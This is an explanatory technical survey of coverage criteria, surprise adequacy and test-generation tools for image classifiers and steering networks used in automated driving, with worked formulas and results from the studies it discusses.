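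The average correlations between coverage and the balance of predictions were slightly positive, so raising coverage did not skew the predictions in general. But it did in a separate experiment, which altered 300 correctly labelled digits, 30 of each kind, until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then labelled 45% of them as eights. Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so making a digit look like an eight to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

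Neuron coverage is flawed as a goal even if each neuron detects one feature. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single picture that contains both covers both neurons, so adding a picture of a stop sign on an empty road doesn't increase coverage. The researchers don't call neuron coverage useless, but they advise against making it the only objective of a test generator.

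In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020), Abrecht, Akila and colleagues reported work aimed at automated driving. The group, from Bosch and the research organisation Fraunhofer, concluded from computer vision experiments that high coverage on existing metrics could not show that a set of test data is sufficient. Four of its members later wrote the chapter "The Good and the Bad: Using Neuron Coverage as a DNN Validation Technique" for *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022). The editors' introduction describes the chapter's metric as useful for assessing how a network was trained and how good it is in the end, which is a more modest role than deciding when testing may stop.

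A driving network only has to work within its operational design domain, the road types, weather and speeds it is designed for. Some activation levels may never occur for any image from that domain, so a set of realistic images might stop well short of 100% coverage no matter how large it is. A carmaker trying to meet a higher coverage target would have to add images that no vehicle camera will record.

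### Scoring a whole layer at once

One reply to these results is that they concern neuron coverage, the crudest criterion. Finer criteria, such as k-multisection coverage, are much harder to saturate. Yuan and colleagues agreed that neuron coverage is too coarse, but they also objected to the finer criteria because these still divide continuous activations into separate states and mostly treat each neuron on its own. Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how much a layer's activations vary across the tests and how much they vary together.

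The calculation starts with the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer. If *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, and a bar denotes its mean over all the tests, then

cov(*i*, *j*) = mean of (*aᵢ* − *āᵢ*)(*aⱼ* − *āⱼ*) over the tests.

This is large and positive if the two neurons rise and fall together, negative if one rises as the other falls, and near zero if they vary independently. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how spread out its activations are. For a layer of *m* neurons,

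layer score = (1/*m*²) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |cov(*i*, *j*)|,

and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. It has no threshold to choose, and it doesn't require the training data, although a tester can use them to set a starting value.

NLC gives a higher score when neurons move together, which is not obviously what a tester wants. Suppose four tests of a two-neuron layer produce the activations (0, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 2). Each neuron has a variance of 1, and their covariance is also 1, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. If the tests produce (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) instead, the variances are unchanged but the covariance is zero, and the score drops to 0.5. Yet combinatorial coverage would rank the second set higher, because only that set exercises every on/off combination.

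Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks. Six were image classifiers, using three designs trained separately on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two were versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and one was a text classifier. To test whether the criteria respond to variety, they compared the full set of test images with two sets made by adding random noise to copies of only 100 of those images. One set was as large as the full test set, and the other was ten times as large. They argued that a good criterion should score the real images highest and the smaller noisy set lowest.

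NLC ranked the test sets in the expected order on all the classifiers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it rose by 1.03 with the real images, 0.47 with the large noisy set and 0.05 with the small one. But neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15 percentage points with the real images and 4.54 with the large noisy set. Most of the older criteria were also highest for the set with the most images. For BigGAN, the comparison used random inputs drawn from fewer classes or in smaller numbers, and NLC again produced the expected order.

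Adding images to a test set can never lower the older coverage scores or the number of errors found. Both will tend to rise with the size of the set, so they can correlate in a study even if coverage has nothing to do with faults.

### The dispute over NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, re-examined NLC on the same six image classifiers. Their main objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test, which coverage should never do. If two tests produce activations of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite.

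Yuan and colleagues foresaw the problem, and their program ignores any test that would lower the score. But the final score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the real test sets 20 times, the gap between the highest and lowest NLC reached 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 10.4% on ImageNet. These gaps are small compared with the differences Yuan and colleagues found between real and noisy sets, but they would matter more to a company comparing two similar test sets or checking whether a few hundred new images had improved one.

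NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to judge what share of the work is done. It adds up scores from every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in all the networks. In a classifier, that layer computes the class scores. NLC therefore mostly measures how widely the network's final outputs vary, and a tester could learn much the same from those outputs alone.

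The critics also disputed the rankings that Yuan and colleagues had used as the correct answer. They argued that 100 images with noise may look repetitive to a person and still produce varied activations. This is a fair point about the network's internal states, but a vehicle tester has good reason to side with Yuan and colleagues, since 100 noisy street scenes still show only 100 streets. The critics have a better case on the altered images that caused no new errors. They created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by imitating common programming and training mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faulty versions, and images with attack-like changes exposed 46. Images that cause no errors in the current network may therefore still be useful for testing the next one.

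Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had helped to develop surprise adequacy, a rival measure that scored poorly in the NLC evaluation. But their arithmetic is easy to check, and they note that their own measure also has no upper limit and becomes a coverage criterion only after a tester sets bounds and divides the range into sections.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

The best result for NLC comes from a fuzzing experiment that the critics accepted as properly designed. A fuzzing program changes inputs at random, keeps the changes that look promising and builds on them. Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 test images and applied changes such as blurring, rotation and altered contrast. The program kept a changed image only if it increased coverage under the chosen criterion. The changes don't rely on an attack designed to cause wrong labels, so the experiment largely avoids the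 problem with adversarial examples. The table gives the errors found and the images kept for ResNet-50.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10: errors / images | ImageNet: errors / images |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Strong activation coverage | 5 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
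| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

Fuzzing guided by NLC found far more errors than random changes did. Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage found fewer in total, because the program rejected most of its images, although a larger share of those it kept caused errors. The images that NLC selected were also somewhat more natural by both measures. Part of that advantage may come from a limit on how far an image could change, which applied only to the guided runs. These results cover only one network design.

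The results from retraining are less encouraging. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images generated with DeepHunter, a fuzzing program guided by coverage. The networks' quality did not rise along with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, which ignores coverage.

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven criteria for guiding fuzzing, three of them structural and four based on distance from the training data. They tested each criterion with three ways of choosing which image to change next, on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The datasets included German traffic signs, and the changes included fog, rain and motion blur.

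The criterion used to guide a run made little difference to the coverage it achieved. Runs guided by one criterion usually came within about 5% of the best result on the others. Runs guided by neuron coverage did not achieve the highest neuron coverage on any of the four collections. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the run guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8% on that criterion in six and a half days. A run guided by a simple measure of distance from the centre of each class reached 79.8% on the same criterion in about two hours.

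Vekariya and colleagues also retrained the networks on the misclassified images from each run. Average accuracy on images from the other runs rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, again with little difference between the criteria. This gain probably overstates the benefit for new scenes, because all the runs altered the same original test images, so the retrained networks had already trained on images similar to those used to test them. The choice of starting images mattered much more than the choice of criterion. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by about 24 points when the program kept returning to a small group of images, and by 84 points when it used the images evenly.

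All 84 configurations used some form of coverage, so the study can't show whether a program that ignored coverage and spread its effort evenly would have done just as well. The random run in the NLC experiment found more errors than several of the guided runs, which suggests that this comparison is worth making. Misclassified variants of known images also don't show how well a criterion detects the faults that developers introduce, such as a poor training setting or a coding mistake. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on such faults, but nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of them.

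## How does surprise adequacy compare a test with the training data?

Surprise adequacy scores an image by measuring how far the network's activations for it lie from the network's activations for the training images. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed the measure on the premise that a network is more likely to make mistakes on images unlike those it was trained on. A company that has to choose which of its street scenes to label needs a score like this for each image, whereas coverage criteria are mainly suited to scoring whole sets.

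### Scoring one image at a time

The activation trace of an image is the list of activations it produces in a chosen layer. In a layer of 128 neurons, the trace has 128 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 128-dimensional space. The tester runs the training images through the network once and stores their traces. A new image is surprising if its trace lies far from the stored ones.

Unlike boundary coverage, a distance reflects both how far an activation lies outside a neuron's training range and whether the combination of activations is unusual. For example, if training images activated the "nose" and "red" neurons separately but never together, a clown's face could lie far from every stored trace even though both neurons stayed within their usual ranges.

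For a classifier, the tester normally compares the new image only with training images that the network gave the same label. A badly written 7 may be unusual for a 7 even if it looks ordinary among digits in general. Because the network supplies the label, nobody has to label the new image first.

Kim and colleagues want a test set to range from familiar images to very unfamiliar ones. They don't regard the most surprising image as the best test, and they point out that an extreme score may only mean that an image is irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

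### Three ways to measure the distance

**Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA)** estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve, the kernel, on every training trace and averages the heights of all these curves at the new trace. Let α(*x*) be the trace of image *x*, *T* the training images with the same predicted class, and *K* the kernel. Then

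density *f*(*x*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ*ᵢ* *K*(α(*x*) − α(*xᵢ*)), added up over all *xᵢ* in *T*

LSA(*x*) = −log *f*(*x*).

The minus sign makes the score rise as the density falls. Suppose the layer has one neuron, the training images gave activations of 1, 2 and 3, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A new activation of 2 has a density of 0.294 and an LSA of 1.2. A new activation of 6 has a density of 0.0015 and an LSA of 6.5.

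The width of the curves affects every score, and Kim and colleagues set it with a standard formula, Scott's rule. They also had to restrict LSA to one layer and drop neurons that barely vary, because the calculation fails numerically with too many neurons.

**Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA)** takes into account how close the classes are to each other. The tester finds the training image *xₐ* whose trace is nearest to the new one and which has the same predicted class. Starting from *xₐ*, the tester then finds the nearest trace with any other predicted class, which belongs to image *x_b*. Double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance:

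DSA(*x*) = ‖α(*x*) − α(*xₐ*)‖ / ‖α(*xₐ*) − α(*x_b*)‖.

If the trace of a new 7 lies 3 units from the nearest training 7, and that training 7 lies 6 units from the nearest other digit, the DSA is 0.5. If the nearest other digit were only 2 units from that training 7, the DSA would be 1.5. The same distance therefore gives a higher DSA where classes lie closer together. DSA requires classes, so it doesn't work for a network that predicts a steering angle. It also depends on individual training images. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) points out that a new image will look unsurprising if it happens to lie near one odd training image.

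**Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA)** replaces the individual training traces with a summary of them. Hyundai's segmentation study introduced it, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, applied it to image classifiers. For each class, the tester calculates the mean trace *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. The score is

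MDSA(*x*) = √((α(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (α(*x*) − *μ*)).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by how much the training traces vary in that direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no covariance:

- The point (2, 0) scores √(2²/4 + 0²/1) = 1.
- The point (0, 2) scores √(0²/4 + 2²/1) = 2.

Both points lie 2 units from the mean, but a deviation of 2 is normal for the first neuron, whose standard deviation is 2, and unusual for the second, whose standard deviation is 1. The formula printed in the 2023 article has Σ instead of its inverse, which would give scores of 4 and 2 and reverse the order. This must be a misprint, because the article's estimate of the computation required includes inverting the matrix. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) prints the inverse but leaves out the square root, which changes the scores but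 not their order.

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single cloud of points. If a class of cars contained only front views and side views, the mean could fall in the gap between the two groups. A trace in that gap would get a low surprise score even though it resembled neither group.

The measures can differ on which images are surprising. On house-number photographs, Kim and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.85 between each pair of the three measures. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between LSA and MDSA was still 0.85, but the correlation between LSA and DSA was only 0.10.

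### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage turns these individual scores into a score for a whole test set. The tester chooses a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, divides the range between them into *n* equal sections, and counts the sections that contain at least one test:

surprise coverage = (sections that contain the score of at least one test) / *n*.

Suppose the range from 0 to 2 is divided into four sections. Tests that score 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.7 reach two of them, so the coverage is 50%. The score of 2.7 doesn't count because it lies outside the range. Each image can reach only one section, so covering all 1,000 sections that Kim and colleagues used requires at least 1,000 images.

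Surprise has no natural maximum, so researchers have to choose the limits by judgement. The 2018 paper started the range at zero, but LSA is negative wherever the density exceeds 1, and the 2023 version added an adjustable lower limit. Likelihood-based coverage of the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was 46.2% in the 2018 paper and 34.3% in the 2023 version, which used a retrained network, a different layer and different limits.

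Surprise coverage also doesn't reflect why an image received its score. A snowy street and a dark tunnel may be equally far from the training data but in different directions. If their scores fall in the same section, adding one to a test set that already contains the other doesn't increase coverage.

When Kim and colleagues added 5,000 adversarial images to the MNIST test set, distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Surprise coverage is therefore more sensitive, but adversarial images are weak evidence of a criterion's value for the reasons given earlier. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) objects that researchers have studied surprise coverage only on such images, which rarely occur in the real world. This objection is slightly too harsh, because the 2018 experiments also included rotated, blurred and partly covered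 road scenes for two steering networks.

### The cost of comparing with every training image

LSA and DSA compare each new image with the stored traces one by one, so they become slow when the training set is large. With the full MNIST training set, Kim and colleagues needed 494 seconds for DSA, 84 for LSA and 8 for MDSA. They recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation.

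Using a random tenth of the training data made the calculations about five times faster on average. The gain was largest for DSA, which ran 13 times faster on the house numbers. The ranking of the images usually stayed close to the original, except on CIFAR-100, where the rank correlation for MDSA fell to 0.64 and LSA failed altogether. A tenth of that training set has about 50 images per class, which is probably too few to estimate how the layer's 64 neurons vary together.

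On ImageNet, MDSA took more than four hours with all 1.28 million training images. With a tenth of them, it took about 27 minutes, at a rank correlation of 0.75. Most of the four hours was spent running the training images through the network, which the tester has to repeat after every retraining.

Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original program to process many images at once. On a desktop computer, the time to score the 10,000 MNIST test images with DSA fell from 132 seconds to 4, with equivalent results. They also found that DSA detected adversarial images almost as well with a third of the training traces as with all of them.

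### Detecting altered images

Kim and colleagues checked whether the scores capture unfamiliarity by using them to separate ordinary test images from adversarial ones. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to the surprise scores of 1,000 images of each kind and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. They reported the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

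Several combinations of layer and attack reached a ROC-AUC of 100% on MNIST. The best result for DSA on CIFAR-10 was 94.53%, for images from the Carlini-Wagner attack at the deepest layer. Results depend heavily on the layer, and they can also differ between versions of the same attack. At one CIFAR-10 layer, LSA detected one version of the basic iterative method attack with a ROC-AUC of 99.77% and another with 51.86%, which is hardly better than guessing.

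Researchers had expected the deepest layer to work best because it represents the most abstract features, but it did so in only 17 of 57 cases in the larger 2023 study. A tester can look for the best layer if examples of the images to detect are available, but no such examples exist for road conditions that nobody has photographed yet.

Weiss and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on MNIST with their own network, which they trained 100 times. They also used corrupted images, with changes such as altered contrast, which are closer to what a camera might record. Both measures worked, but less well on the corrupted images. The average ROC-AUC for DSA was 97% on adversarial images and 84% on corrupted ones, compared with 92% and 78% for LSA. Although the 100 networks had the same design and training data, the result for LSA on adversarial images ranged from 88% to 96%. Weiss and colleagues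 advise averaging LSA over several trained networks, which doesn't suit a carmaker that wants to test the one network it will install.

### Does surprise predict errors?

To test whether surprise also predicts wrong labels, Kim and colleagues sorted unaltered test images from least to most surprising and measured the network's accuracy on growing portions of the list. Accuracy fell as they added the more surprising images, for every classifier they tested, on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. They compared this order with a random one, so the result shows that surprise predicts errors somewhat, but not that it is the best available predictor.

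Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared surprise adequacy with the network's own confidence. A classifier usually converts its class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the simplest measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the largest of them. They sorted the test inputs by each measure and scored how early the misclassified inputs appeared. A random order scores about 50%, and higher scores are better. The table shows average scores over 100 trained networks for unaltered inputs. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and IMDb contains film reviews.

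| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 87.5% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 55.8% | 152 s |
| DSA | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| MDSA | 89.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 65.8% | 60 s |
| 1 − largest class value | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |

Simple confidence ordered the errors better than every surprise measure on all four collections, and it took about a second. LSA did no better than chance on CIFAR-10. Weiss and Tonella left out adversarial images because an attack that only just changes the winning class leaves the network unsure, which gives confidence measures an unfair advantage. On sets that included corrupted inputs, confidence still did best, although DSA came within a percentage point of it on clothing. Splitting each class into clusters should help MDSA with the gap between front and side views, but it made MDSA's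 results worse on all four collections.

A more recent comparison, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result. It used 15 methods to select between 50 and 200 inputs for labelling. DSA selected the most misclassified inputs in 21 of 22 classification settings, which covered digits, film reviews and Android apps. It selected an average of 125 inputs, of which an average of 105 were misclassified. DeepGini, another confidence measure, found an average of 59.

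Weiss and Tonella scored the order of the entire test set, while Zhang and colleagues counted errors only among the first inputs selected. A method can put a hundred errors at the top of a list and still order the rest poorly. This may not explain all of the difference in their results, since the networks and programs also differed. On unaltered film reviews, more than 90% of DSA's selections were errors, although DSA had done worse than confidence on that collection in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues' measure is closer to what matters to a company with a small labelling budget, but their result needs a replication.

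For steering networks, where DSA is unavailable, their results were less favourable to surprise. LSA found 45 errors on average, compared with 38 for random selection and 66 for neuron coverage. Surprise measures are still common baselines, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) includes six among its 23.

A network doesn't always make an error on an image that is far from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues used LSA to select unaltered MNIST images, the selections contained about four errors on average, the same as random selections. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly if the unfamiliar part doesn't matter to the task. In Kim and colleagues' study, some road scenes with high surprise scores were barely distorted and just had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training set.

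A network can also mislabel a test that is close to its training data. If it mislabels a training image, it will mislabel an exact copy used as a test, but the copy's DSA is zero because its trace matches a stored one. The Carlini-Wagner images in the 2018 paper are a less artificial example. At the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, they had lower LSA scores than ordinary test images, although the network labelled only 9% of them correctly.

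The missed pedestrian in a dark coat is again the more worrying case for driving. If the person barely changes the network's activations, the trace will resemble those of empty roads from the training set. The surprise score will then be low for the same reason that the network misses the pedestrian.

### Choosing images for retraining

The 2018 paper's strongest claim was that using surprise to guide retraining could improve accuracy on adversarial images by up to 77.5%. Kim and colleagues selected 100 adversarial images from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lower half, the lower three quarters or the full range, and each time trained the network a little longer on them. The 77.5% is a relative figure from one MNIST experiment, in which accuracy was 15.6% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter and 27.7% after retraining on images from the full range, a difference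 of 12 percentage points. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations.

In 2023 the same authors repeated the experiment with more networks, and the full range gave the best results in 39 of 66 configurations. Most differences were small, and the comparable MNIST figures were now 24.6% and 28.9%. They withdrew the stronger claim and warned against using surprise alone to guide retraining. A high score indicates that the training data lacked such an image, but other missing images may be more useful for retraining.

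Later results support that caution. In classification experiments by Zhang and colleagues, retraining on inputs selected by DSA lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points on average, the worst result of the 15 methods, while k-multisection coverage raised it by 4.37 points. Weiss and Tonella found DSA about as good as confidence for selecting retraining inputs, but neither helped much. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted clothing images, both improved accuracy by about 1.4 points more than a random selection of the same size.

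## How are test images generated for classifiers and steering networks?

Surprise scores can only rank street scenes that a company already has, so they can't find snow in a collection recorded in dry weather. A test generator makes new images, usually by altering existing ones, called seeds. Nobody has labelled the new images, so the tester also needs an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the network's outputs are correct.

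### Making several networks disagree

DeepXplore, the 2017 tool for which Pei and colleagues devised neuron coverage, needs no labels for its test images because it compares several networks trained for the same task. If one network classifies a picture as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong. Software testers call this method differential testing.

The program starts from a seed that all the networks assign to the same class, *c*. It picks one network, *j*, at random, and a neuron, *n*, that no test has activated yet. It then changes the image *x* so as to increase

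Σ*ₖ* *Fₖ*(*x*) − *λ*₁ · *Fⱼ*(*x*) + *λ*₂ · *fₙ*(*x*).

Here *Fₖ*(*x*) is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, the sum covers every network except *j*, and *fₙ*(*x*) is the activation of neuron *n*. The total rises if network *j* gives class *c* a lower probability while the other networks' probabilities stay high. It also rises if the idle neuron *n* becomes more active. The tester sets *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to balance these aims.

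Suppose three networks give "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the program has picked the third, *λ*₁ is 1, and the neuron term is switched off. The total is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. A darker version of the picture might get 0.85, 0.75 and 0.3, which total 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.3 = 1.3. The program would move towards the darker version, even though the first two networks' probabilities also fall slightly.

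To find such changes, DeepXplore calculates the gradient, which shows for each pixel how fast the total would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It takes a small step along the gradient, recalculates, and repeats this until network *j* disagrees with the others. It then saves the image, updates its record of covered neurons and goes on to the next seed.

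Without restrictions, this search could produce meaningless pixel noise. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only three kinds of change to an image: lightening or darkening all of it by the same amount, covering one small rectangle, or adding several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: MNIST, ImageNet, PDF files, Android apps and road images from Udacity, an online education company that published camera recordings along with the human driver's steering angles. Using 2,000 seeds per run, they found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each MNIST network, at least 1,969 for each ImageNet network and at least 1,720 for each steering network. In one case, a network steered left for a road image but right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. On average, the program needed less than a second per disagreement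 on a laptop. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the largest steering network had only 1,560 neurons.

The neuron term contributed less than the paper's emphasis on coverage suggests. In three MNIST runs, adding it raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues still considered it worthwhile because the images became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the total pixel difference between each new image and its seed, so an image that had simply changed more counted as more diverse. They are right, though, that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of quality, because tiny changes to one image that causes a disagreement can produce many more with the same cause.

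Differential testing also can't detect an error that all the networks share. If every network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, they agree, and the test passes. Networks that are too similar rarely disagree. When Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-1 on data that differed by a single image, the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

### Changing the road but not the steering angle

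A carmaker that has only one network can use a metamorphic relation instead. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) did this in DeepTest, a tool for networks that steer from camera images. DeepTest can change an image's brightness or contrast; shift, enlarge, shear, rotate or blur the image; or add fog or rain with photo-editing filters. The metamorphic relation is that the steering angle should stay nearly the same after any of these changes, if the change is small enough.

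DeepTest also searches for combinations of changes that raise neuron coverage:

1. Take a seed and apply two randomly chosen changes, each with a random strength.
2. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image has activated, keep it, and put both changes in a queue to try again.
3. After a set number of failed attempts, continue from the most recently kept image.

For the convolutional part of a network called Chauffeur, this search generated 254 images from 100 seeds and covered 88% of the neurons. Applying single changes to the same seeds produced 7,000 images and covered 75%. The search therefore raises coverage efficiently, although higher coverage is weak evidence that the tests are better.

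The relation needs a tolerance, because a car can follow the same road safely at slightly different steering angles. DeepTest accepts the prediction for an altered image if

(*θ*ₕ − *θ*ₐ)² ≤ *λ* · MSE,

where *θ*ₕ is the human driver's angle, *θ*ₐ is the prediction for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. This means that a less accurate network gets a more lenient test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepRoad*, compared the predictions before and after the change with each other instead, and tried fixed tolerances of 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°.

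Suppose the driver steered 2° left on a dry road, and Chauffeur predicts 4° left for the photograph. The tester then adds rain to the photograph, and Chauffeur predicts 9° right.

- **DeepRoad's check:** the two predictions differ by 13°. The network fails with a tolerance of 10° and passes with 20°.
- **DeepTest's check:** the prediction in the rain is 11° from the driver's angle. Chauffeur's mean squared error is 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. With *λ* set to 5, the tolerance is √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or 13.7°, so the network passes.

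The network passes DeepTest's check even though it turned right where the driver turned left. DeepRoad's check can miss a different kind of error, one that is the same with and without rain. If Chauffeur had predicted 20° right in both cases, it would pass because the two predictions match. DeepTest would report a failure, because 20° right is 22° from the driver's angle.

Tian and colleagues tested the networks Chauffeur, Rambo and Epoch, which had placed third, second and sixth in a Udacity competition. With *λ* at 5, they reported 6,339 failures, 4,112 of them from Rambo in fog. The totals depend heavily on *λ*. Across the three networks, added rain caused 6,133 failures with *λ* at 1, 741 at 5, and 63 at 10.

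They also retrained Epoch on two thirds of the foggy and rainy images. On the remaining third, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Both parts came from the same recording and used the same filters, so this result doesn't show how the network would perform in real rain.

### Making the weather look real

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's simulated weather was unrealistic. DeepTest draws rain as lines over a sharp picture, although a wet windscreen blurs the view. It makes fog equally thick everywhere, although distant objects should fade more than near ones. A network might fail on such an image only because the filter is unrealistic.

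DeepRoad generates test images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks together, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained their GAN on Udacity's sunny scenes and on 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos.

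DeepRoad learns to convert sunny road scenes into snowy ones without photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. Each kind of weather has an encoder, which turns a scene into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a generator, which turns such a list back into an image. To make a sunny road snowy, DeepRoad encodes the scene with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snowy generator. Training also penalises any difference between a scene and the version converted to snow and back to sun, which makes the networks more likely to preserve the road.

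The table shows how many predictions changed by more than the tolerance in three steering networks from the Udacity community.

| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Chauffeur and Rwightman have far fewer failures at the wider tolerance, but Autumn's count in rain doesn't change. The Udacity car can steer only 25° to either side, so a change of more than 40° covers most of its 50° range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The generator may also cause some of the failures, because Autumn steers by the apparent motion between successive frames and DeepRoad repaints each frame separately. If the painted rain or road texture shifts from one frame to the next, the apparent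 motion may be meaningless.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the GAN can also remove trees or cars from a scene. If the driver was steering around a car that the GAN removed, the original steering angle is no longer correct.

### Keeping the changes that reach new states

Fuzzing programs make their changes at random, so they don't need a gradient. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adds random noise to an image and compares the resulting activations, usually from one of the last layers, with those from earlier tests. If the nearest earlier activations are further away than a set distance, the program keeps the image and may alter it again. This resembles surprise adequacy, but it measures distance from earlier tests instead of from the training data.

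The oracle in TensorFuzz is any condition that the tester can write as a program. In one experiment, the condition was that the network produced "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately built an MNIST classifier with unsafe arithmetic. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. The image doesn't need to look like a digit here, because "not a number" is an error for any input.

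TensorFuzz was also tested on two versions of a digit classifier, one that stored its numbers with 32 bits and one that used 16, a reduction developers often make to fit a network onto a small device. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed, while random search found none. This use of fuzzing is practical for vehicles because the installed network may be a compressed version of the one that developers tested.

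*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the fuzzing program whose images helped little in retraining, looks for wrong labels, so its changes must leave the digit or object recognisable. It uses most of the same changes as DeepTest, but not fog or rain. It applies at most one shift, enlargement, shear or rotation to an image, because several in a row could make the image unrecognisable. Changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise can accumulate within limits. If they affect only a small share of the pixels, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the full range of pixel values. DeepHunter treats an image within these limits as having the same label, and reports an error if the network's prediction changes.

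DeepHunter alters images in batches, keeps a batch if it raises the chosen coverage criterion, and is more likely to pick batches that it has rarely altered. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each combination of seven classifiers and six criteria. Across the seven classifiers, it found a total of about 19,500 errors when guided by neuron coverage and 54,200 when guided by a criterion that tracks the least active neurons in each layer.

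Those totals partly reflect how much each criterion let the images change. For the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet-20, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. After that, DeepHunter kept no altered images, so it could only apply one more change to the images it already had, and it found no errors. When a criterion's coverage keeps rising, changes accumulate in the images. This produces more errors, but it also makes it less safe to assume that the original label still applies.

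### Searching inside a generative model

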